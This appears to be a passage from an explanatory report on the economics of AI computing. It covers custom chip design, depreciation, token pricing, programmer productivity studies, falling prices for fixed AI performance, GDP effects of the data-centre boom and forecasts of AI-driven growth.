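The formula can imply absurdly long chip lifetimes, such as a T of 46 years with 27,000 chips, but a simpler comparison gives a similar answer. If the buyer replaces either kind of chip after four years, a chip that is ten times as fast is worth ten times the price of the slower one, or $1,000. That leaves $950 per chip for design, so about 32,000 chips would cover the $30 million.

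Rewriting software raises the threshold. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 per line, a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million, and one the size of Microsoft Office adds about $500 million. Google's early neural networks had at most 1,500 lines each, so at that price rewriting one would have cost $16,500 or less. (Google also had to write the software that runs the chip, which is a much larger job.)

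In a 2021 journal article, Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a "fast lane" with powerful specialised chips and a "slow lane" with general ones. Each user who moves to the fast lane takes away revenue that would have paid for better general chips, which gives the remaining users more reason to move.

### Who designs chips now

Google easily uses enough chips to justify the cost of designing its own. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Spread over that quarter's chips alone, a $30 million design would add $37.50 to the cost of each chip, and a $1 billion design would add only $1,250.

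The reason for designing a chip has since changed from gaining speed to avoiding Nvidia's markup. Thompson and Spanuth compared specialised chips with CPUs, but Google's alternative to its own chip today is an Nvidia GPU, which is also specialised. Their model assumes equal markups, whereas Nvidia's are very high. Suppose a company can design a chip that only matches a $35,000 B200 and have it made for $15,000, including the manufacturing partner's profit. It saves $20,000 per chip, so a $1 billion design pays for itself after 50,000 chips.

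Only a few companies buy AI chips in very large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, thanks to the TPUs it designs. Microsoft and Meta also design chips but make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Amazon's large Trainium data centres show that it makes Trainium chips in volume, but Epoch AI is less confident in its estimates of Trainium sales than in those for any other major chip.

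Not every large cloud company designs its own chips. Oracle builds its clusters from Nvidia and AMD chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. It rents the clusters to outside customers, whose programs often depend on Nvidia's CUDA. OpenAI, one of Oracle's customers, is designing its own inference chips with Broadcom.

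Custom chips have also made Broadcom a much bigger company. Its quarterly revenue from AI chips grew by 221% in a year to $16.7 billion, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

### Renting a share of the design

A start-up that can't order 27,000 chips can rent one by the hour. At $2.50 an hour, 1,000 hours on an H100 cost $2,500, which includes a tiny share of the chip's design cost. Google has also begun selling whole TPU systems. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic agreed to take at least a million TPUs, and argues that customers gain from adopting them "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia then has to offer better terms.

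Because companies can rent AI chips, their size matters less than whether their programs suit the chips. A small company can use the best chips for suitable work, but a large one can't use them to speed up an old accounting system full of branching rules, however much it spends. Suitable programs also gain by different amounts. According to Nvidia figures cited by Thompson and Spanuth, moving to GPUs made a plasma-physics program five times as fast and the AlexNet image network more than 35 times as fast.

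Their feedback loop is harder to confirm. AI spending also pays for some general chips, since each of Nvidia's NVL72 racks contains 36 CPUs.

### Contracts and tokens

Data centres take years to build, so suppliers want customers to commit before construction starts. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, or $60 billion a year. Such contracts also bring in outside lenders and investors. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion pays for one gigawatt for Anthropic. If every gigawatt costs as much, the total will be about $700 billion.

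An AI laboratory can bear the risk that its customers leave, as Anthropic does. Traditional software companies rarely faced this problem because serving one more user cost them almost nothing.

An AI model uses chip time for every token it reads or writes, so providers usually charge software developers by the token. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens at its release. At that price, a coding agent's request with 142,000 input tokens costs 28 cents before any discount for cached text, and an agent may make 200 requests in one session. A customer's bill therefore depends on how much its employees use the model, whereas a traditional software licence costs the same per user regardless of use.

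Spending on AI tools can grow very quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that put no limit on its programmers' use of AI. Spending on one coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of code changes per programmer rose about 1.7-fold, so the cost of tokens per change rose more than tenfold.

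In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, about 20% of respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their company's use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). AI takes up more than a tenth of the IT budget at 28% of respondents' companies (Fortune, 2026). But AI also saves some companies money on software. In the survey, 32% said their company had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

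### How long does a chip last?

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a $40,000 chip with a four-year life adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses, while one with an eight-year life adds $5,000. The longer life raises reported profit without bringing in any more cash.

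The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips last. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Amazon has made a change partly in line with Burry's view. According to 李 in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, it cut the assumed life of its data-centre equipment from six years to five because AI was changing so quickly, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet kept six.

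Chips rarely wear out quickly. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google rented out its P100 GPUs until nine years after their launch, and Microsoft rented out its V100s for eight years. In one research cluster, engineers replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% comes from misreading Meta's records, which counted interrupted jobs rather than failed chips.

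Zeoli objects that companies spread a chip's cost evenly, although chips earn most of their money early. Over six years, an even split charges $6,667 a year for the $40,000 chip. If the chip's earnings instead fall by 28% a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues assumed hardware loses value, matching the cost to the earnings would charge about $13,000 in the first year and $2,500 in the sixth. A company that is expanding quickly has mostly young chips, so equal yearly charges make its current profits look too high, even if six years is the right lifespan.

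The recent rise in H100 rents counts against this, but it reflects a shortage, and rents could fall sharply once supply catches up.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doubts that the assumed lives are unreasonable and puts more blame on accounting rules. US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, and companies apply a change in an asset's estimated life only to future years. If the owner of the $40,000 chip cuts its life from six years to five after three years, the remaining $20,000 must be depreciated over two years. The yearly charge for the same chip rises from $6,667 to $10,000.

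Rajgopal points out that even if old chips still work, the accounts may be wrong and the investment may not earn enough.

### Lessons from electric motors

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David wrote that many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but the surge in American factory productivity came in the 1920s.

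*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that redesigning work and training staff are investments, but official statistics mostly record their cost and miss the asset they create. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a day, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the process. Output falls to 90 units with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If all 100 employees then produce 120 units a day, measured productivity jumps. Plotted over time, it dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

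If AI follows this pattern, small gains today could still be followed by large ones. But gains would also be small if AI were of little use to most companies. A better test is whether companies that reorganise gain more, and whether the stages of work that haven't changed limit the gains.

### Wide use, little profit

Surveys of AI use give very different totals. In September 2023, 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 the share was about 10%. It jumped to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question to any business function. It is now about a quarter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

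Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages the Bureau's survey results up to October 2026 and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Surveys of executives give higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

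Much of this use is light. More than two-thirds of those executives use AI regularly, but the average is only 1.5 hours a week. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

AI's effects on companies are small so far. Nine in ten executives surveyed said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their companies over the past three years. The executives expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their company's operating profit. That 37% was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of companies using AI on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44%.

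The share of "high performers", companies that attribute at least 5% of profit to AI and call its effect significant, was also flat, at about 6%. The 37% alone would not show whether companies that already benefited were benefiting more.

The high performers are much more likely to have redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing processes, as David's account predicts. This is weak evidence, though. Well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and using AI, and a company that sees early profits from AI has more reason to reorganise. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganisation, and its figures rely on what respondents believe about their own companies.

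### Where programmers' gains go

Programming offers better evidence because software records each step of the work. In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), within a year. The records cover 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase, but the company reached its target only in the tenth month. He and colleagues estimated AI's effect by comparing the change in programmers' output after they started using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain gains. Programmers also chose how much to use AI, so the study can't determine the exact size of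 its effect.

As programmers made more changes, the median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, and the share they later reversed stayed flat. But the load per reviewer doubled. To keep up, the company expanded automated review from about 19% of changes to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

AI adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% may not be a real gain. This resembles the difference between a factory built for electric motors and one that kept its old shafts, but the newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, which may explain some of the difference.

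He and colleagues counted code changes rather than finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work beyond code changes, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

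| Stage | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of 0.25. If both have equal weight, this means

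output = (½ × earlier output<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Doubling both the earlier output and human effort would double the result. Doubling the earlier output alone raises it by 21%, and even unlimited earlier output raises it by only 26%. Making code even easier to write would then achieve very little until people or machines could also review and release it faster.

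Customers are another bottleneck. The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to find them. The study may miss part of the benefit because it leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which McKinsey's figures suggest is becoming more common.

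### What comes from the chips and what from the models

Custom designs, long contracts and the depreciation dispute all arise because AI chips are expensive, sell in huge numbers and improve quickly. Charging by the token stems only partly from the chips, since they set the cost of each token but the model determines how many tokens a task takes.

The changes in programming come mainly from the models. A 2022 autocomplete tool would not have written whole pull requests, even on a faster chip. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects grew with each generation of tools and followed the timing of major model launches. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, but too few programmers were still working without AI for a strong test. Neither study compared the same model on different chips.

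Chips therefore affect most users through price. From 2023 to 2025, the average performance per dollar of newly sold AI chips rose 2.35-fold. If token prices changed in proportion to chip costs, the $856 of monthly use at He and colleagues' company would have cost about $2,000 at 2023 prices. Cheaper chips would help the fifth of McKinsey's respondents whose companies have limited their AI use because of cost, but would do much less for a company whose reviewers are already overloaded.

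## What has cheaper AI computing done for the economy?

The price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but the measured effect on US output is still small. The data-centre boom adds little to American GDP because the US imports most of the equipment. Productivity growth has picked up, though nobody has shown how much of that is due to AI. Forecasts range from a gain of less than 1% over a decade to growth faster than any in history, mostly because economists disagree about how many tasks computing can take over.

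### The price of a fixed level of performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it costs to run a model through a whole test. This avoids a trap in price lists, since a reasoning model can charge less per token than an older model and still cost more because it writes far more tokens. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted this formula:

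log(price) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × log(score / (1 − score)) + β<sub>2</sub> × time

β<sub>2</sub> gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. The main results use only models that were good value when they appeared, meaning that no earlier model had scored higher for less money.

The study separates the causes of falling prices by comparing the trend for all models with the trend for open-weight models alone. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so providers can't charge much more for it than the chips cost, and falling prices should mostly reflect better technology. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, competition is probably reducing profit margins. Dividing the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware leaves the part that comes from better methods.

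| | GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | AIME (school maths competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| 90% interval | 2.4–11.5× | 5.3–25.9× |
| Yearly fall, open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Due to competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Due to hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Due to methods | 3.2× | 3.3× |

(The competition figures come from dividing the first row by the third.)

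On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the fall in price on the science questions and a seventh on the maths. Gundlach and colleagues may have slightly overstated even these shares. They assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so that a dollar buys 1.43 times as much each year. But the title of the Rahman analysis they cite gives a yearly improvement in performance per dollar of around 30%, or 1.3×. Using 1.3× raises the contribution of methods to about 3.6×, while Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49× lowers it to 3.1×, so methods contribute much more than chips in every case.

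The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, not just those that were good value, the price of a given science score fell by only 1.2× a year, and the data were compatible with no fall at all. For SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, the main estimate is 4.7×, but it rests on 13 data points and the interval runs from 0.7× to 32×. Prices fell 31× a year among models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7× among those with the lowest.

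Customers who always want the best model now pay more. The price of running the top-scoring model on these tests rose 3× to 18× a year, because newer models are larger or reason for longer. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much of it, that answer costs ten times as much. Among the good-value models, about half of the improvement in science scores came with higher spending per test. A company satisfied with last year's performance therefore gains most from falling prices.

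### Which price of computing?

Even ordinary computing is hard to price. Coyle and Hampton's tests showed that throughput kept improving quickly after 2005 but single-task speed did not. The measured price of computing would therefore have fallen less if it was based on single-task speed than if it was based on throughput.

Official statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, partly using standard speed tests, to estimate how much of a rise in spending on computers reflects more computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) object in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that this method treats a unit of computing power as equally valuable in every use.

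Shortages can also push computing prices up for a while, even as the technology improves. According to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026), prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of decline. So the trend towards cheaper computing, which held for AI chips up to the end of 2025, did not hold for every buyer in 2026.

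### Weather, proteins and oil

Older uses of computing show what a long fall in its price can achieve. Thompson and colleagues collected records of computing power and performance in chess, Go and three economically important fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 observations |
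| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 models |
| Offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 observations, all from BP |

Weather forecasting is the best-documented case. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each affects its neighbours, so halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times as much computing. The US weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power by 48% a year from 1956 to 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Computing power explained 73% of the variation in error for seven-day forecasts, a smaller share than for three-day forecasts.

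"Explained" here describes a correlation. Any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will be correlated, and algorithms improved over the same period as computers. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' own tests. For example, NOAA can let a calculation that normally takes one hour run for two, to see what a computer twice as fast would achieve. Such tests are good evidence that computing improves forecasts, but they don't confirm that it caused 94% of the improvement.

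The evidence from the other two cases is weaker. For protein folding, the team reviewed about 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five models. For oil, it planned to study four companies but had too little data, or data it didn't trust, for three of them.

The BP estimate also can't be taken literally. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth alone would have raised the share of successful wells by 228 points. Over the same years, the estimated effect of running out of easy places to drill, 14 points a year, would have lowered it by 294 points. Both trends ran steadily through the period, which makes their effects very hard to separate.

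The shape of the relationship is more reliable than the percentages. In all five fields, performance improved by roughly equal steps each time computing was multiplied by ten. AI chips have recently provided 49% more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, a weather agency with a constant budget could improve its forecasts by a third of a degree in just under six years. At 8% a year, the rate at which general-purpose chips improved between 2008 and 2013, the same improvement would take 30 years. An agency that didn't want to wait would have to pay almost ten times as much for computing.

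Small improvements can still be valuable. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, and drilling one offshore well costs $650 million on average.

### Do better models make people faster?

Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali measured the same link for language models. The first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks in total. Each translator worked with one of 13 models or with none. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made translators 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

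In a later paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable task and another $15 if experienced professionals rated it at least five out of seven.

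Having any model raised basic earnings per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. People took about 8% less time with a model that was one year newer. The gain was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing. It was only 4.8% for work that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart and emailing it, and that smaller gain could have been due to chance.

Merali then split the yearly gain between computing and methods. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time, and training compute had grown 6.1× a year, so computing contributed 4.8 points of the 8.3-point yearly gain (measured in logarithms). This gives the paper's headline split of 56% for computing and 44% for everything else.

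The evidence for this split is weak. If computing had no effect, a result as large as the measured one would occur by chance about 31% of the time. The yearly trend is better supported, but part of the 8% may come from the one-off benefit of getting any model rather than from progress between models. This is because the analysis assigns people without AI the date November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

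Taken at face value, the effect of training compute is also small. It would take more than eleven tenfold increases in training compute alone to halve the time a task takes.

When models did the analytical tasks alone, those with ten times the training compute scored about half a point higher on quality, and the best averaged more than six out of seven. But people scored about 4.35 whether they used strong or weak models. They improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse, even though submitting a strong model's answer unchanged would often have earned them the bonus.

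This suggests that human involvement can limit the benefit of better models, much as overloaded reviewers did at the software companies in the previous section. But the participants used a plain chat window with almost no other tools, on tasks of an hour or less. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026, which can do long tasks without a person editing each draft.

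### AI spending and GDP

Spending on chips and data centres affects the economy before anyone uses them. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from what people and organisations buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company building a data centre spends $75 million on foreign equipment and $25 million on American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Imports are subtracted only to remove foreign production already counted in investment, not because buying foreign chips makes the country poorer.

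People often quote either what AI investment adds to US growth or what imports of AI equipment subtract from it, but not both. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports analysts' calculation that imports of AI equipment reduced US growth by about 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter.

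The two figures measure different things. Much of the equipment behind the 1.5 points also counts as investment, which raises growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares the two effects for the third quarter and finds that they were about equal in size. The direct effect of computers, chips and software on growth was therefore close to zero, though this leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. Slok's figure is hard to reconcile with that result unless it counts spending before subtracting imports.

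The whole economy grew quickly in that quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending as well as software and the AI build-out. Imports may also have been unusually high because buyers hurried to bring in equipment before a 15% tariff on polysilicon products took effect on 4 December, as Kommersant reports.

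A single quarter is a poor guide, and a full estimate has to include indirect effects. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the actual boom with a scenario in which data-centre spending followed its 2015–2022 trend. The build-out costs about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, of which 1.3 percentage points are above the trend. He assumed that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which leaves extra domestic spending of about 0.3% of GDP.

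The model's estimate is also 0.3%. This is the total effect on the level of GDP since mid-2024, so it adds little more than 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. The total rises to 0.6% if it includes the extra spending by people who feel richer because share prices have risen.

The boom also displaces some other activity. The US economy was already close to full employment, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates, and AI projects compete with others for builders. Furman reports that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, well short of a recession.

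Furman stresses that this is just one model. It also leaves out any productivity gains from using the data centres, and the biggest forecasts for AI depend on those gains.

### How much can ten times more hardware add?

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A common type has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With hardware and one other input, such as human labour, each given equal weight, it is

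output = (½ × hardware<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × other input<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If both inputs start at 1 and hardware grows tenfold while the other input stays fixed, the resulting output depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of the two inputs, which gives 3.2. When σ is 2, ρ is ½ and output becomes (½ × 3.16 + ½)², or 4.3.

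| Elasticity (σ) | 10× hardware | 100× hardware | 1,000× hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× |

The three cases look fairly similar after the first tenfold increase but then diverge widely. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits the gain, here to a doubling, however much hardware is added, while at 1 or above there is no limit. Data from a period of moderate hardware growth may therefore not show which case applies.

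Equal weights greatly overstate the gains for today's economy. The amount of AI computing that companies bought each year grew almost twelvefold between 2023 and 2025, but no country's output tripled. If hardware has a weight of 2.5%, about the share of US GDP spent on the build-out, a tenfold increase in hardware raises output by only 2%, 6% or 11% for the three elasticities.

The weight can change, though. When an input gets cheaper, its share of total spending falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. Chips' performance per dollar has risen sharply while the share of GDP spent on AI has gone up, which seems to suggest that σ is above 1. But companies are also spending in the hope of future profits, and better models have created new uses for chips. Either could raise the share even if σ is below 1.

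### Modest forecasts

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect over ten years by multiplying four numbers. These are the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that would be worth automating in that time, the labour cost saved on each, and labour's share of the cost of a task:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

Merali used the same framework and got 20%. He kept the first and last numbers but assumed that AI would be worth using for every task it could affect, because running a model costs so little compared with professional wages. This raises the result more than fourfold. He also replaced the 27% saving with a productivity gain of 175%, which he got by starting with the 81% gain in his experiment and assuming that tasks would take 8% less time each year for five more years. This multiplies the result by another 6.5.

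His second change mixes up two different quantities. Someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the original time, so the saving on a task is 64%, not 175%. How much the whole economy gains then depends on whether people want much more of the work that has become cheap, which is again a matter of elasticity. If s is the affected share of costs (0.199 × 0.57, or 11%) and A is the gain in productivity (2.75), then

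total gain = (s × A<sup>σ−1</sup> + 1 − s)<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

For σ = 2, this gives exactly Merali's 20% gain. The gain is 12% for σ = 1 and 10% for σ = 0.5. All three are much larger than Acemoglu's 0.7%, so most of the disagreement is about how many tasks companies will find worth automating and how much time AI will save on each.

Both calculations keep the list of affected tasks fixed for ten years. Neither allows for AI that speeds up research or learns to do the remaining tasks.

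### Forecasts of very fast growth

The models that predict very fast growth require AI to take over nearly all tasks, but they don't require a high elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines do a share *a* of the tasks at almost no cost and without limit, and people do the rest as before. Output then rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*).

| Share of tasks that machines do | Highest possible output |
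|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's two shares multiplied) | 1.05× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 99% | 100× |

Workers freed from the automated tasks could move to the others, which would raise output further. But most of the gain would still come from automating the last few tasks.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) builds on this idea. In the model, investment in chips and better methods increases the effective supply of computing, which lets AI do a growing share of tasks. The extra output then pays for more chips. The essential tasks that people still do limit growth until machines can do everything. After that, growth depends on how fast the economy can build more machines.

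If, for example, each dollar of machines produces $1 of output a year, their owners reinvest 30% of it, and machines lose 20% of their value each year, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year. If better technology doubles the output per dollar, the stock grows by 40% a year. Workers can't multiply nearly this fast, which is why current economies don't grow this way.

Jakub Growiec and colleagues divide production into "hardware", which is everything that performs physical action, including human muscle, and "software", which is everything that provides instructions, including human thought. Machines can replace people within each category, but hardware and software complement each other. Shortages of factories, robots and energy would therefore limit even extremely capable AI, and lasting fast growth would require more hardware as well as more software.

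Basil Halperin and colleagues focus on research, where better software can speed up the development of better chips and vice versa. Suppose AI does all the research, and 1% more effective computing eventually leads to 0.7% better software and 0.5% better chips. Neither feedback loop could sustain itself alone, because each gain is smaller than the original 1%. Together the gains total 1.2%, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. If they were 0.5% and 0.3%, they would total only 0.8%, and each round would be smaller than the last. Researchers have only rough estimates of these numbers, and small differences in them determine whether the improvements grow or shrink.

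The hardware loop is also much slower than the software one. New chip designs need factories, and ASML plans to increase its output of the machines those factories depend on by about 30% a year. A model that ignores these delays can be wrong about the timing of growth by many years, even if it gets the direction right.

### Attempts to measure the elasticity

There is no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for the whole economy, and studies of narrower activities disagree. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 between code and human effort in software development. For research and development in general, Growiec and two co-authors estimated 0.7 to 0.8 between equipment and research labour. Because that is below 1, more equipment alone would eventually stop helping.

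In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing. The result depended on which version of their model they applied to the data. In one version, the elasticity of substitution was about 2.6, which implies that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In another, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it was about zero, which implies that they could hardly do so at all.

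The formula may also be wrong for some uses. With an elasticity of 1, every tenfold increase in hardware multiplies output by the same factor. In weather forecasting, each tenfold increase instead reduced the error by the same number of degrees, which is much slower progress unless each further degree is worth more than the last.

### What the productivity statistics show

If AI has begun to raise output per worker, official statistics should eventually show it. Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output rose at the same rate, while hours worked didn't change.

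Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.4% over a full year, compared with a first estimate of 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. The full-year increase is more informative than the quarterly figures, which vary a lot.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
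| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Annual productivity growth is 0.8 percentage points higher than in the years before the pandemic. But the current period began three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused all of the improvement. The latest rate is also only slightly above the average since 1947, and manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the past year.

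Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment of any kind, or when companies meet a burst of demand before hiring more workers. The second explanation fits a quarter with strong consumer spending and no increase in hours worked.

The forecasts imply very different contributions from AI to annual productivity growth. Acemoglu's 0.7% over ten years comes to 0.07 points a year, which would be too small to see in these data. Merali's 20% comes to 1.8 points a year, or three-quarters of current productivity growth. A contribution that large is hard to believe when nine in ten executives in a large survey see no effect at their own companies. Those executives expect AI to add 1.4% over the next three years, which would be nearly 0.5 points a year, or about a fifth of current growth.

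Furman believes that AI has started to raise productivity slightly: "If you squint, you can see signs of it". *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), describes the usual order for technologies with many uses. Costs fall and abilities improve first, then companies invest and adopt, and gains appear in national statistics last. A delay would therefore not be surprising, and small gains in 2026 are compatible with both Acemoglu's forecast and much larger ones. The present figures fit a contribution from AI of anywhere between zero and a few tenths of a point a year.
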